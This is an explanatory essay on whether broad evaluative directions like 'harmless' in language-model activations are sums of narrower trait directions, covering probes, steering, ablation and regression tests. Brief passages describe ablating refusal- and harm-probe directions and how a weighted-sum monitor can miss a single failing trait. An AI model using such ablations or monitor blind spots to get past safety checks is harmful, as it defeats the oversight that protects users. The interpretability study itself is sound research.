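# Whether Broad Evaluative Concepts in Language Models Are Sums of Simpler Trait Directions

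## Concepts as directions inside a language model

A large language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, its activations. For many concepts, from "written in French" to "dishonest", researchers have found a direction in the space of these numbers along which the activations move when the concept is present. Some of the concepts are broad judgements, such as "harmless". Others are narrower, such as "honest", "non-manipulative" and "caring". Suppose a researcher has a direction $r$ for each of these four. Is the one for "harmless" roughly a weighted sum of the other three? That is, do weights exist for which

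$$r_{\text{harmless}} \approx w_1\, r_{\text{honest}} + w_2\, r_{\text{non-manipulative}} + w_3\, r_{\text{caring}}\ ?$$

The same question arises for "moral" and its parts, such as fairness and loyalty, and for good character and its separate virtues. The sum is plausible as an account of what the English words mean, since anyone explaining what makes an assistant harmless would probably soon mention honesty and care. But a model's activations may not combine in the same way, because training rewards the model for predicting text and doesn't specify how the directions should lie relative to one another.

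### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, for each token. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running vector. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

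$$x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(x_i)$$

The vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. If a researcher adds another vector partway through, the later layers process it as part of this sum. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the word vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a fixed offset separated male words from their female counterparts. The pattern was less reliable than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies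 on an early test and under 30% on a larger one. The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Nelson Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Lee and colleagues count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

What does the hypothesis claim? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often run together. One is that the activations $f(x)$ for a text $x$ are a weighted sum of vectors, one per concept:

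$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is its representation vector. If this holds, adding more of $a_i$ should give the model more of concept $i$. This is the steering sense of the hypothesis. In the reading sense, each concept also has a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers its strength by an inner product, $b_i \cdot f(x) \approx z_i(x)$. Reading is more demanding than steering. Garg and colleagues prove that reading every concept with a fixed linear probe requires the number of dimensions to grow almost with the square of the number of concepts active at once. With a suitable non-linear decoder, the number of dimensions only needs to grow linearly.

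A linear probe can also read a concept from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that linear probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A probe gives evidence that a representation has formed, but to get evidence that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes to match.

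The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false. Some transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and one kind of recurrent network encodes a token's position in nested shells. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has a lot of support but is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test is not one of them. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. One of their examples, from Nanda and colleagues (2023), shows how much the choice of concept matters. Probes trained on a model that plays the board game Othello were right only 62 to 75% of the time when they classified pieces as "black" or "white", but 99% of the time when they used "mine" and "yours". A failure to find a direction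 for "harmless" might likewise mean that the researchers did not test the model's own version of the concept.

The mathematical arguments for linear directions mostly concern the final layer, but experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15.

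### Superposition, and why small overlaps mean little

A space with a few thousand dimensions can contain only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model represents far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which they called superposition. They observed this in small artificial networks.

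*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates interference between concepts with five directions in a plane, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.31. If two neighbouring concepts are both active at strength 1, a reading along the first direction returns 1.31 instead of 1, with the extra 0.31 coming from the second concept. This works tolerably if only a few concepts are active at once. High-dimensional spaces can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than the plane, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension.

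Some overlap is still unavoidable. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$, the Welch bound (1974) says that at least one pair must satisfy

$$|\cos| \ \geq\ \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.016. Two random directions typically overlap by about the same amount, one over the square root of the dimension, or 1/64. A cosine of 0.02 between "honest" and "written in French" is therefore about what chance would produce. Because most pairs of directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular is only weak evidence that training pushed the two concepts apart. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier claims about the geometry of unrelated concepts.

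Larger overlaps need explaining, but shared meaning is only one possible explanation. In toy models, concepts that often occur together can have positively aligned directions, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. Honesty and care presumably occur together in text more often than they would by chance, so a model could align their directions to save space. A model can still tell two concepts apart when their directions are strongly aligned. Garg and colleagues show that representation vectors can be highly correlated and still readable if each concept's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors.

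The theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) addresses which concepts deserve their own direction. It starts from the same weighted sum, with few concepts active per text, and treats the directions as words in a dictionary for describing texts. Informally, any dictionary with one word fewer that still describes every text perfectly must use twice as many words for some text. By that standard, "harmless" would not be a basic word if other words could always replace it without making descriptions much longer. But the theorem assumes that every combination of concepts occurs, which is doubtful for evaluative concepts because few texts are caring, manipulative and harmless at once.

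### Two ways of finding a direction

Difference in means is the simpler method. A researcher collects a set $P$ of texts that have the concept and a set $N$ of texts that lack it, records the activations at one layer and one token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f(x)\ -\ \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f(x)$$

If activations are the weighted sum given earlier, it is easy to work out what this vector contains. Writing $\bar z_i$ for the average strength of concept $i$ in a set,

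$$r = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{\,P} - \bar z_i^{\,N}\right) a_i$$

The direction $r$ reflects every concept that is stronger on average in one set of texts than in the other. If the harmless texts happen to be more polite, or shorter, the "harmless" direction will point partly toward politeness or brevity. Researchers therefore prefer matched pairs of texts that are similar in topic and form and differ only in the concept under study, but such pairs are hard to write for evaluative concepts.

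The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text has the concept:

$$p(x) = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot f(x) + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting to labelled examples determines the weight vector $w$ and the threshold $b$, and $w$ then serves as the direction.

The two methods can give different directions for the same concept, and a small example from Garg and colleagues shows why. If the concepts "cat" and "happy" have, for example, the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then a probe that detects "cat" without responding to "happy" must be perpendicular to the "happy" vector. That probe points along (1, −0.75), and its cosine with the "cat" vector is only 0.8.

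Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*: a difference in means is a displacement and a probe is a measuring instrument, and they look alike only because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In practice, the two seem about equally good at detection. Shi and colleagues report a comparison over 500 concepts in which neither significantly outperformed the other. For steering, however, Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, cite an earlier experiment on truthfulness in which vectors taken from probes worked significantly worse than differences of activations. A comparison between a broad direction and narrow ones should therefore use directions obtained by the same method.

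### Steering and ablation

Once a researcher has a direction, two operations test what it does. Both appear in compact form in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), with $r$ scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

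$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\, r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of steering, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. Doubling the vector's length doubles the strength of steering at the same $\alpha$ but doesn't affect ablation, which depends only on the vector's direction. Yao and colleagues observe that the best-known study of refusal, by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, used the same difference in means for both methods, at its natural length for steering and rescaled for ablation, and reported both results as evidence for a single direction.

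Yao and colleagues also warn that cosines depend on how one measures the space. Inside an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, one can stretch some of the internal vectors and compensate elsewhere, which changes the cosines between those vectors but leaves the model's output exactly the same. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is safer to compare directions there.

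### An example with three numbers

Shrink the residual stream from thousands of numbers to three. Let the average activation be (4, 3, 2) over a set of harmless texts and (2, 1, 1) over a set of harmful ones. The difference in means is (2, 2, 1), a vector of length 3. Suppose the same method gives (1, 0, 0) for "honest" and (0, 1, 0) for "caring". Then

$$(2, 2, 1) = 2 \times \text{honest} + 2 \times \text{caring} + (0, 0, 1)$$

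The weighted sum alone is (2, 2, 0), and its cosine with the "harmless" direction is 0.94. The leftover, (0, 0, 1), accounts for one ninth of the "harmless" direction's squared length, so it would be fair to describe that direction as roughly a weighted sum.

We can apply both operations to a text with the activation (3, 0, 3), which is honest but indifferent, along the "harmless" direction scaled to length 1. A reading is the inner product of the activation with this direction.

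| | Activation | Honest reading | Caring reading | Harmless reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Steered, α = 3 | (5, 2, 4) | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Ablated | (1, −2, 2) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Steering toward "harmless" raised both honesty and care. Ablating the "harmless" direction removed most of the text's honesty and pushed its caring reading below zero. Neither intervention explicitly targeted the honesty or care direction.

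### What makes a concept evaluative

"Harmless", "honest" and "evil" are evaluative concepts because they express a judgement, whereas "written in French" only describes a text. Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, which do little more than evaluate, from thick ones, which also describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Väyrynen, 2025) lists kind, courageous, tactful, selfish, boorish and cruel as thick. To call someone cruel is to condemn them and to say something about how they treat others' suffering. Calling someone honest likewise praises them and describes their dealings with the truth.

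Philosophers have long disputed how evaluation and description combine in concepts like "honest", which Vayrynen calls the "combination question" in the 2016 version of the entry. If the praise in "honest" and "caring" were the same separable ingredient, a model's directions for the two concepts might share a component. There is less reason to expect a shared component if evaluation and description cannot be separated. The philosophy cannot settle what a model does, and its distinction between thin and thick concepts does not exactly match the one between broad and narrow concepts. "Harmless", for example, is broad but not thin, because it describes the absence of damage.

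### Why the answer matters in practice

A developer monitoring a deployed model for bad behaviour would rather track one direction than fifty. Whether one is enough depends partly on how closely a sum of narrower directions matches the broad one, but even with a close match, the broad direction can miss failures. In the example above, the honest but indifferent text (3, 0, 3) has a "harmless" reading of 3, and so does (0, 3, 3), which is caring but not at all honest. Because a high score on one trait can offset a low score on another in a weighted sum, an alarm based on the total may not go off when a single narrow behaviour goes wrong. The text (0, 0, 9) also reads 3, entirely because of the remainder, so a remainder that is a small share of the direction can still dominate the reading on a particular text.

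If a broad concept were a true sum of trait directions, steering toward it would conveniently move all the narrow behaviours in fixed proportions, but a developer could not strengthen one behaviour without also changing the others. Levine calls activation steering "often brittle and unreliable". Shi and colleagues describe a 500-concept comparison that scored steering from 0 to 2 for fluency, instruction-following and presence of the concept. Difference-in-means steering averaged 0.239, while prompting the model averaged 0.894. Stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well. The benchmark did not test how steering toward one concept affected others, so a developer steering toward "harmless" could not use it to predict the effect on "honest".

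Auditing would start with the narrow concepts, because they are easier to check. People can usually agree on whether a statement is a lie, but they agree less often on whether an answer is harmless. If the broad direction were close to a sum of narrow ones, an auditor could test each narrow direction against clear examples and have some grounds for trusting the broad one. This would not work if the narrow directions left a large remainder, because part of what the model treats as "harmless" would then match no named concept that the auditor could test.

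## How to test whether one direction is a sum of others

If a researcher finds that the "harmless" direction lies close to a weighted sum of "honest", "non-manipulative" and "caring", the model's notion of harmlessness might consist of those three traits. The same result could also appear if all four directions share a component, or if the researcher computed the "harmless" direction from a mix of honest texts and caring texts.

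### Three pictures

In the sum picture, the broad direction consists of the narrow ones, apart from a small error $e$:

$$r_{\text{broad}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, r_i + e$$

In the shared-axis picture, the model has one direction $s$ for the broad concept, and every narrow direction contains it along with a remainder $u_i$ of its own:

$$r_i = s + u_i, \qquad r_{\text{broad}} \propto s$$

Honesty and care might share something like approval, for example, and "harmless" would be that shared part alone.

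In the third picture, the broad word covers separate things. Harmful texts may be violent, fraudulent or cruel, and the model may have a direction for each kind but none for "harmful" as such. A harmful text $x$ then differs from its harmless twin $x'$ only along the direction for its own kind, $j(x)$:

$$f(x) - f(x') \approx r_{j(x)}$$

A difference in means returns a vector even when the collection mixes several kinds of text. If there are six equally common kinds, and their directions are perpendicular and equal in length, that vector has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, with each of the six directions, but no single text's difference points along it. To detect this case, a researcher has to look at the individual differences as well as their average. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that a difference in means is an exact summary only when the individual differences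 point roughly the same way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality that steering was more reliable where the individual differences agreed more closely in direction.

A commenter in an online discussion suggested an intermediate view, in which the generic "goodness" vector is only the first of several principal components. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation in a set of vectors each accounts for. The later components would represent subtler and partly opposing conceptions of goodness, and the commenter guessed that fewer than ten would cover most of the variation. If so, the vectors would share one axis, and what remained of them after removing it would fit into a small subspace.

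A broad concept may also require each of its traits separately instead of adding them up. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats a concept as the region where the reading for each of its attributes passes a threshold, so that a bird is whatever flies, has feathers and lays eggs. If "harmless" worked this way, extra honesty could not make up for missing care, whereas in a weighted sum it could. Xiong tested this on word categories such as animals, plants and events, so it may not carry over to evaluative concepts.

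### Concept hierarchies

The most developed version of the shared-axis picture comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They reason that if a vector really represents "animal", then adding it should make the next word more likely to be an animal without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. From this they prove that the vector for a parent concept is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent:

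$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \left(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}\right)$$

A child category's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a perpendicular offset. The theorem requires vectors with definite lengths, which Park and colleagues fix by requiring every animal word to have the same inner product with the "animal" vector. It also requires a special inner product, which they estimate by whitening, or rescaling the space of output word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. In the small model Gemma-2B, they estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For nouns, the projections of held-out category members onto their category's vector were close to the predicted value of 1, while those of random words were close to 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors.

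The theorem covers only cases where every instance of the narrow concept is also an instance of the broad one. Fraud plausibly meets this condition as a kind of harm. Honesty is not a kind of harmlessness, because accurate instructions for poisoning someone are honest but harmful. The hierarchy therefore suits categories of harm better than virtues.

The evidence for the perpendicular offsets is also weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the same code on other concepts and found that joy and sadness were perpendicular too, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Nonsense categories of random objects were also perpendicular, and an untrained matrix of random word vectors gave the same geometry. Whitening pushes word vectors apart, and high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway.

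The critique includes a made-up hierarchy that bears on whether one direction is a sum of others. Suppose some tokens have mutually perpendicular whitened vectors, three of them are "bleggs", and one of those three is a "lant". With the length that Park's definition requires, the "blegg" vector is the average of its three members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and "lant" is (1, 0, 0). The difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to "blegg". The parent is therefore a weighted sum of its children, and each child is also the parent plus a perpendicular offset, so finding perpendicular offsets can't establish which description is right.

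Two later papers moved away from exact perpendicularity. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another. Successive principal components separate broad categories first, then finer ones, and the concept directions need not be exactly perpendicular. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Ito and colleagues studied the middle layers and names several tokens long, neither of which Park's method can handle. They recovered the parent of an item such as "Tokyo" with 74 to 84% accuracy, compared with less than 2% when they shuffled the parent labels.

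### The regression and its baselines

The basic test is a regression. Find the weights that bring the sum of narrow directions as close as possible to the broad one, call the result $\hat r$, and report the share of the broad direction's squared length that it explains:

$$R^2 = \frac{\|\hat r\|^2}{\|r_{\text{broad}}\|^2}, \qquad \hat r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat w_i\, r_i$$

The share of the broad direction's squared length that its best fit accounts for is the squared cosine between the two. In the earlier three-number example, where "harmless" was (2, 2, 1), the share was 8/9.

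Whether 0.3 is a high or a low share depends on what other directions would have scored. On average, $k$ random directions in $d$ dimensions explain a share of $k/d$. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.0015 for six directions and 0.013 for 55. Any one random set will score somewhat above or below this average. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calculates that the spread of a related measure is about 3.9 times larger for one direction than for fifteen. The spread is also easy to simulate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, drew 10,000 random unit vectors to get the chance distribution for a test with two narrow directions.

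Beating random directions from the full space is easy, however, because activations vary mostly within a much smaller subspace. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) counted about 60 dimensions, out of 4,096, in which the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model vary appreciably. Six random directions within a 60-dimensional subspace would explain about 10% of any other direction in it, and 55 would explain about 92%. The count of 60 is probably too low, because it comes from 200 prompts, which cannot reveal more than 199 dimensions. Even so, $k/d$ with the full $d$ understates how much $k$ random directions within the subspace would explain.

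A better comparison uses real but mismatched concepts. If "honest" and "caring" explain "harmless" no better than "loyal" and "fair" do, the fit is not specific to honesty and care. Reblitz-Richardson made this comparison for moral dilemmas, where the matching pair of moral concepts explained 2.7 times as much as mismatched pairs.

The mismatched baseline also helps to separate the sum picture from the shared-axis one. Reblitz-Richardson measured an average cosine of 0.26 between the directions for six moral concepts. Suppose a family of narrow directions all have exactly this cosine with one another, and their remainders are mutually perpendicular. We can then calculate how much of the broad direction a matching pair and a mismatched pair would explain:

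| If the broad direction is | Matching pair explains | Mismatched pair explains |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the matching pair | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| the shared axis | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Under the shared-axis picture, any two members of the family do equally well.

Another control is to repeat the regression on word counts, since the directions for "honest" and "harmless" might be close only because texts about them use similar words. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed difference-in-means vectors for 201 mathematical concepts whose definitions determine which includes which. The vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related but not which one included the other. Word statistics that ignore word order, taken from the same texts, captured the closeness equally well or better. After Gangloff removed what these statistics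 explained, the vectors no longer reflected closeness at all.

Noise in the directions also limits how much any fit can explain. If two halves of the data give "harmless" directions with a cosine of 0.8, even the true direction accounts for only about 80% of either estimate's squared length. Adding another narrow direction can never lower $R^2$ on the data used for the fit, so a fair test fits the weights on one half and evaluates them on the other.

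### Where the broad direction comes from

Sometimes the regression cannot fail. Suppose a researcher has $m_i$ examples of each narrow concept, $m$ in all, and one set of neutral texts with average activation $\nu$. The direction for concept $i$ is $r_i = \mu_i - \nu$, where $\mu_i$ is the average over its examples. To get a "harmless" direction, the researcher pools all the examples and subtracts the same neutral average:

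$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i m_i\, \mu_i - \nu = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\left(\mu_i - \nu\right) = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, r_i$$

The pooled direction is exactly the average of the narrow ones, weighted by their shares of the dataset, so $R^2$ is 1. If half of the texts are honest, honesty gets a weight of one half. The same would hold if the narrow concepts were "French", "polite" and "about tennis". It also holds if each example is paired with its own neutral example, as long as the pooling keeps every pair.

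The broad direction must therefore come from independent data. New texts of the same kinds aren't enough, because a new batch of honest, caring and non-manipulative texts in the same proportions has about the same average as the old one. The broad direction would still be a sum of the narrow ones by construction, apart from a little noise. The researcher needs texts that people labelled "harmless" or "harmful" without seeing a list of the narrow concepts. The same problem can also go unnoticed when a language model writes the broad dataset from a prompt that lists the narrow concepts as examples.

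### What a common set of neutral texts does

Neutral texts can cause trouble even with independent data. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average activation over all the concept texts together, and write each concept's average as $\mu_i = \bar\mu + t_i$, so that $t_i$ is what sets concept $i$ apart from the rest. Subtracting a common neutral average gives

$$r_i = \left(\bar\mu - \nu\right) + t_i = g + t_i$$

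Every direction contains the same vector $g$, which reflects any difference between the concept texts in general and the neutral ones. If the concept texts are dialogues and the neutral ones come from an encyclopedia, $g$ will largely be a direction for dialogue. With $g$ and the $t_i$ roughly perpendicular to one another, the cosine between any two of these directions is

$$\cos(r_i, r_j) \approx \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

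where $\|t\|$ is the typical length of the $t_i$. This comes to 0.5 if $g$ is as long as a typical $t_i$, and 0.8 if it is twice as long. A broad direction built with the same neutral texts contains $g$ as well. In the case with a cosine of 0.5, six narrow directions would explain 43% of the broad one even if the concepts had nothing to do with each other. The result looks like a shared axis, or like a sum, but it comes from the choice of neutral texts.

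Gangloff removes the common component by centring, which means subtracting the average over all concepts instead of a neutral average. Centring removes $g$, but it would also remove a genuine shared axis, so it can't be used to test the shared-axis picture. It also creates an artificial sum, because centred vectors add up to zero and each therefore equals minus the sum of all the others. If "harmless" were included in the centring, regressing it on the other concepts would give a perfect fit with every weight at −1.

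Matched pairs are a better remedy, because features that both texts in a pair share, such as dialogue, cancel out. The resulting direction could still reflect any other feature that all the concept texts have and all their matches lack, such as emotional intensity.

### Why a sum and a shared axis look alike

Even with clean data, the sum and shared-axis pictures predict almost the same broad direction. Take $k$ unit directions with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, and mutually perpendicular remainders. Now let $s$ and $u_i$ have length 1, so that each narrow direction is

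$$r_i = \sqrt{c}\; s + \sqrt{1-c}\; u_i$$

When we add them up, the shared parts line up and the remainders do not. The sum has a component of $k\sqrt{c}$ along $s$, while its perpendicular part has a length of only $\sqrt{k(1-c)}$. The cosine between the sum and the shared axis is therefore

$$\frac{k\sqrt{c}}{\sqrt{k^2 c + k(1-c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

At $c = 0.26$ it grows quickly with the number of concepts:

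| Number of narrow concepts | Cosine between their sum and the shared axis | Share of the axis that they explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 55 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If a regression on 55 narrow directions explains 95% of the "harmless" direction, harmlessness may be a sum of those 55 concepts, but a model with a single "harmless" axis that is weakly present in each narrow concept would give the same figure. A high share explained is therefore less informative when the list of narrow concepts is long.

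The two pictures differ only in what remains of each narrow direction after the broad direction is removed. If the broad direction was the shared axis, the remainders are the $u_i$, with cosines of 0. If it was the equal-weight sum, the remainders must add to zero, which forces their average cosine to be $-1/(k-1)$. For six concepts that average is −0.20, which is easy to distinguish from chance overlaps of about 0.016, but for 55 it is only −0.02. Real remainders won't be exactly perpendicular, so it is also useful to steer with a remainder to check whether the narrow behaviour depends on more than the common part.

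The online guess about goodness can also be stated in terms of principal components. In the example with six concepts, the first component, computed without centring, accounts for 38% of the total squared length and each of the other five for 12%, so there is no sharp drop after the second or third. A few components would account for almost all of the squared length only if the remainders also overlapped with one another.

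### Unstable weights

The weights are often a poor guide to which narrow concept matters most, because when two narrow directions are nearly parallel, a small error in the broad direction can change the weights completely. Suppose "honest" is (1, 0) and "non-manipulative" is (0.995, 0.1), which are less than six degrees apart. If the broad direction, "harmless", is (0.9975, 0.05), each gets a weight of one half. Tilting the broad direction by about three degrees, to (0.9975, 0.1), gives "non-manipulative" nearly all the weight, while tilting it the other way, to (0.9975, 0), gives "honest" all of it. A somewhat larger tilt makes one of the weights negative, which could suggest that honesty makes a text less harmless. The fit is perfect in every case, and three degrees is well within the error of a direction estimated from a few dozen texts.

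The weights become less stable as the directions overlap more. For six directions with pairwise cosines of 0.26, the variance of each weight is only about 20% higher than it would be if the directions were perpendicular. At 0.9, it is more than eight times what it would be with perpendicular directions. The total share explained is much more stable than the individual weights, so researchers who report weights should recompute them on resampled texts and report how much they vary.

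### The choice of inner product

The share of a direction that other directions explain depends, like a cosine, on the inner product used to define lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves linear relations between vectors but can change the angles between them. An exact sum therefore stays exact after such a change, but a close approximation may become a poor one because the size of its error is measured as a length.

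In the three-number example, stretching the third axis by a factor of ten changes "harmless" from (2, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 10). The best weights are still 2 and 2, but the cosine between "harmless" and the weighted sum falls from 0.94 to 0.27. If the later layers undo the stretch, the model's outputs stay the same.

Most researchers use the ordinary inner product on the residual stream, a reasonable default. One could argue for whitening the activations instead, because a small shift along an axis where texts vary little may matter as much as a large shift along an axis where they vary a lot. But whitening also made joy perpendicular to sadness, so it can hide the overlap that a shared axis would produce. A sum that holds in both sets of coordinates deserves more confidence than one that holds in only one.

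### Steering with the fitted sum

The regression only compares vectors. To test whether the broad direction and the fitted sum $\hat r$ have the same effect on the model's behaviour, a researcher can steer with each of them, with the leftover $r_{\text{broad}} - \hat r$, and with a random direction of the same length. If the broad direction is a sum of the simpler ones, the fitted sum should change behaviour about as much as the broad direction does, and the leftover should have little effect. The random direction gives a baseline for the effect of any push of that size. In Sakata and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, moving an item to a different parent (for example, Paris from France to Germany) succeeded 56% of the time with the fitted directions and 0.14% with random ones.

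Steering along a direction raises readings along it almost automatically, so the researcher has to judge the resulting text. In Gangloff's steering experiments, inserting one sentence about a mathematical concept raised the concept's reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and a judge model readily detected the change. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge model detected no change.

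Even if the fitted sum steers like the broad direction, the two may not be the same representation, according to Venkatesh and Kurapath. For weak steering, the model's output scores change by approximately $\alpha J v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $v$ is the steering vector, and the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activations. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves the effect unchanged. Infinitely many vectors would therefore steer alike, and no experiment on outputs could pick out the "real" one.

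In tests on two models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations, which counts as negligible by convention. The tests also compared difference-in-means vectors with principal components of the same activations. For sentiment in the Llama model, the two produced similar scores even though their cosine was −0.54.

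The similar scores may partly reflect coarse measurement. Two nearly opposite vectors would also score alike if neither changed the trait much. In the smaller model, adding the perpendicular direction typically shifted the model's raw output scores about as much as steering itself had, so vectors with similar trait scores still differed in their full effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath also acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions in which activations barely vary are the ones that don't affect the output. Still, Braun's results support the practical point, because seven ways of phrasing the training prompts gave steering vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but performed similarly well.

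The steering test can therefore give stronger evidence against the sum hypothesis than for it. If steering works with the broad direction but fails with the fitted sum, the part of the broad direction that the sum leaves out contains something the model uses. If both have similar effects, the fitted sum is adequate for steering that behaviour, but the model may still represent the broad concept in some other way.

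## Harmfulness and its categories

Safety datasets sort harmful requests into categories such as fraud, malware and hate speech, which gives researchers a starting point for breaking harmfulness down. But these categories are kinds of harm, not traits like honesty or care. Even if the direction for "harmful request" were a sum of directions for these categories, that would not show how harmlessness relates to those traits.

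### Fifty-five probes that nearly coincide

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones. All 55 probes used the same harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The team trained the probes on the attention output, one of the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream, because they performed slightly better on it than on the residual stream. Their mean accuracy on held-out text was 0.90.

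Shah and colleagues then stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. The resulting singular directions are principal components computed without centring. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the squared length that the $k$-th direction accounts for, the effective rank at a threshold $\tau$ is the number of directions needed to reach a share $\tau$ of the total:

$$K(\tau) = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2} \geq \tau\right\}$$

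The effective rank at a 95% threshold was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. One direction also dominated in a Qwen model, but it accounted for a smaller share.

For 55 vectors of equal length with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, the first direction accounts for $(1+54c)/55$ of the total. This share reaches 95% only when $c$ is about 0.95, which would put the probes about 18 degrees apart. That is surprisingly close, given that the dataset's categories range from terrorism to tailored financial advice, which includes tax planning.

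The result resembles the shared-axis picture. It can't be evidence for the sum picture, because Shah and colleagues had no independent direction for general harmfulness. They used the first singular direction instead, which is by definition a weighted sum of the 55 probes.

There is also little sign that what remains of each probe concerns its own kind of harm. When Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors, the clusters matched the dataset's broad categories no better than chance (a mean adjusted Rand index of 0.0003, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). They also ranked words by how strongly each probe responded to them, and nine of the top ten words for "weapons" at layer 16 were also in the top ten for "data theft" at layer 19, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the".

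Shah and colleagues then ran an ablation experiment. They removed either the first singular direction or all 55 probe directions while the model answered 100 prompts asking for harmful content, and a second model judged the answers. They also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Directions removed | Safe responses | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.55 |
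| First singular direction | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All 55 probe directions | 0.91 | 0.51 |

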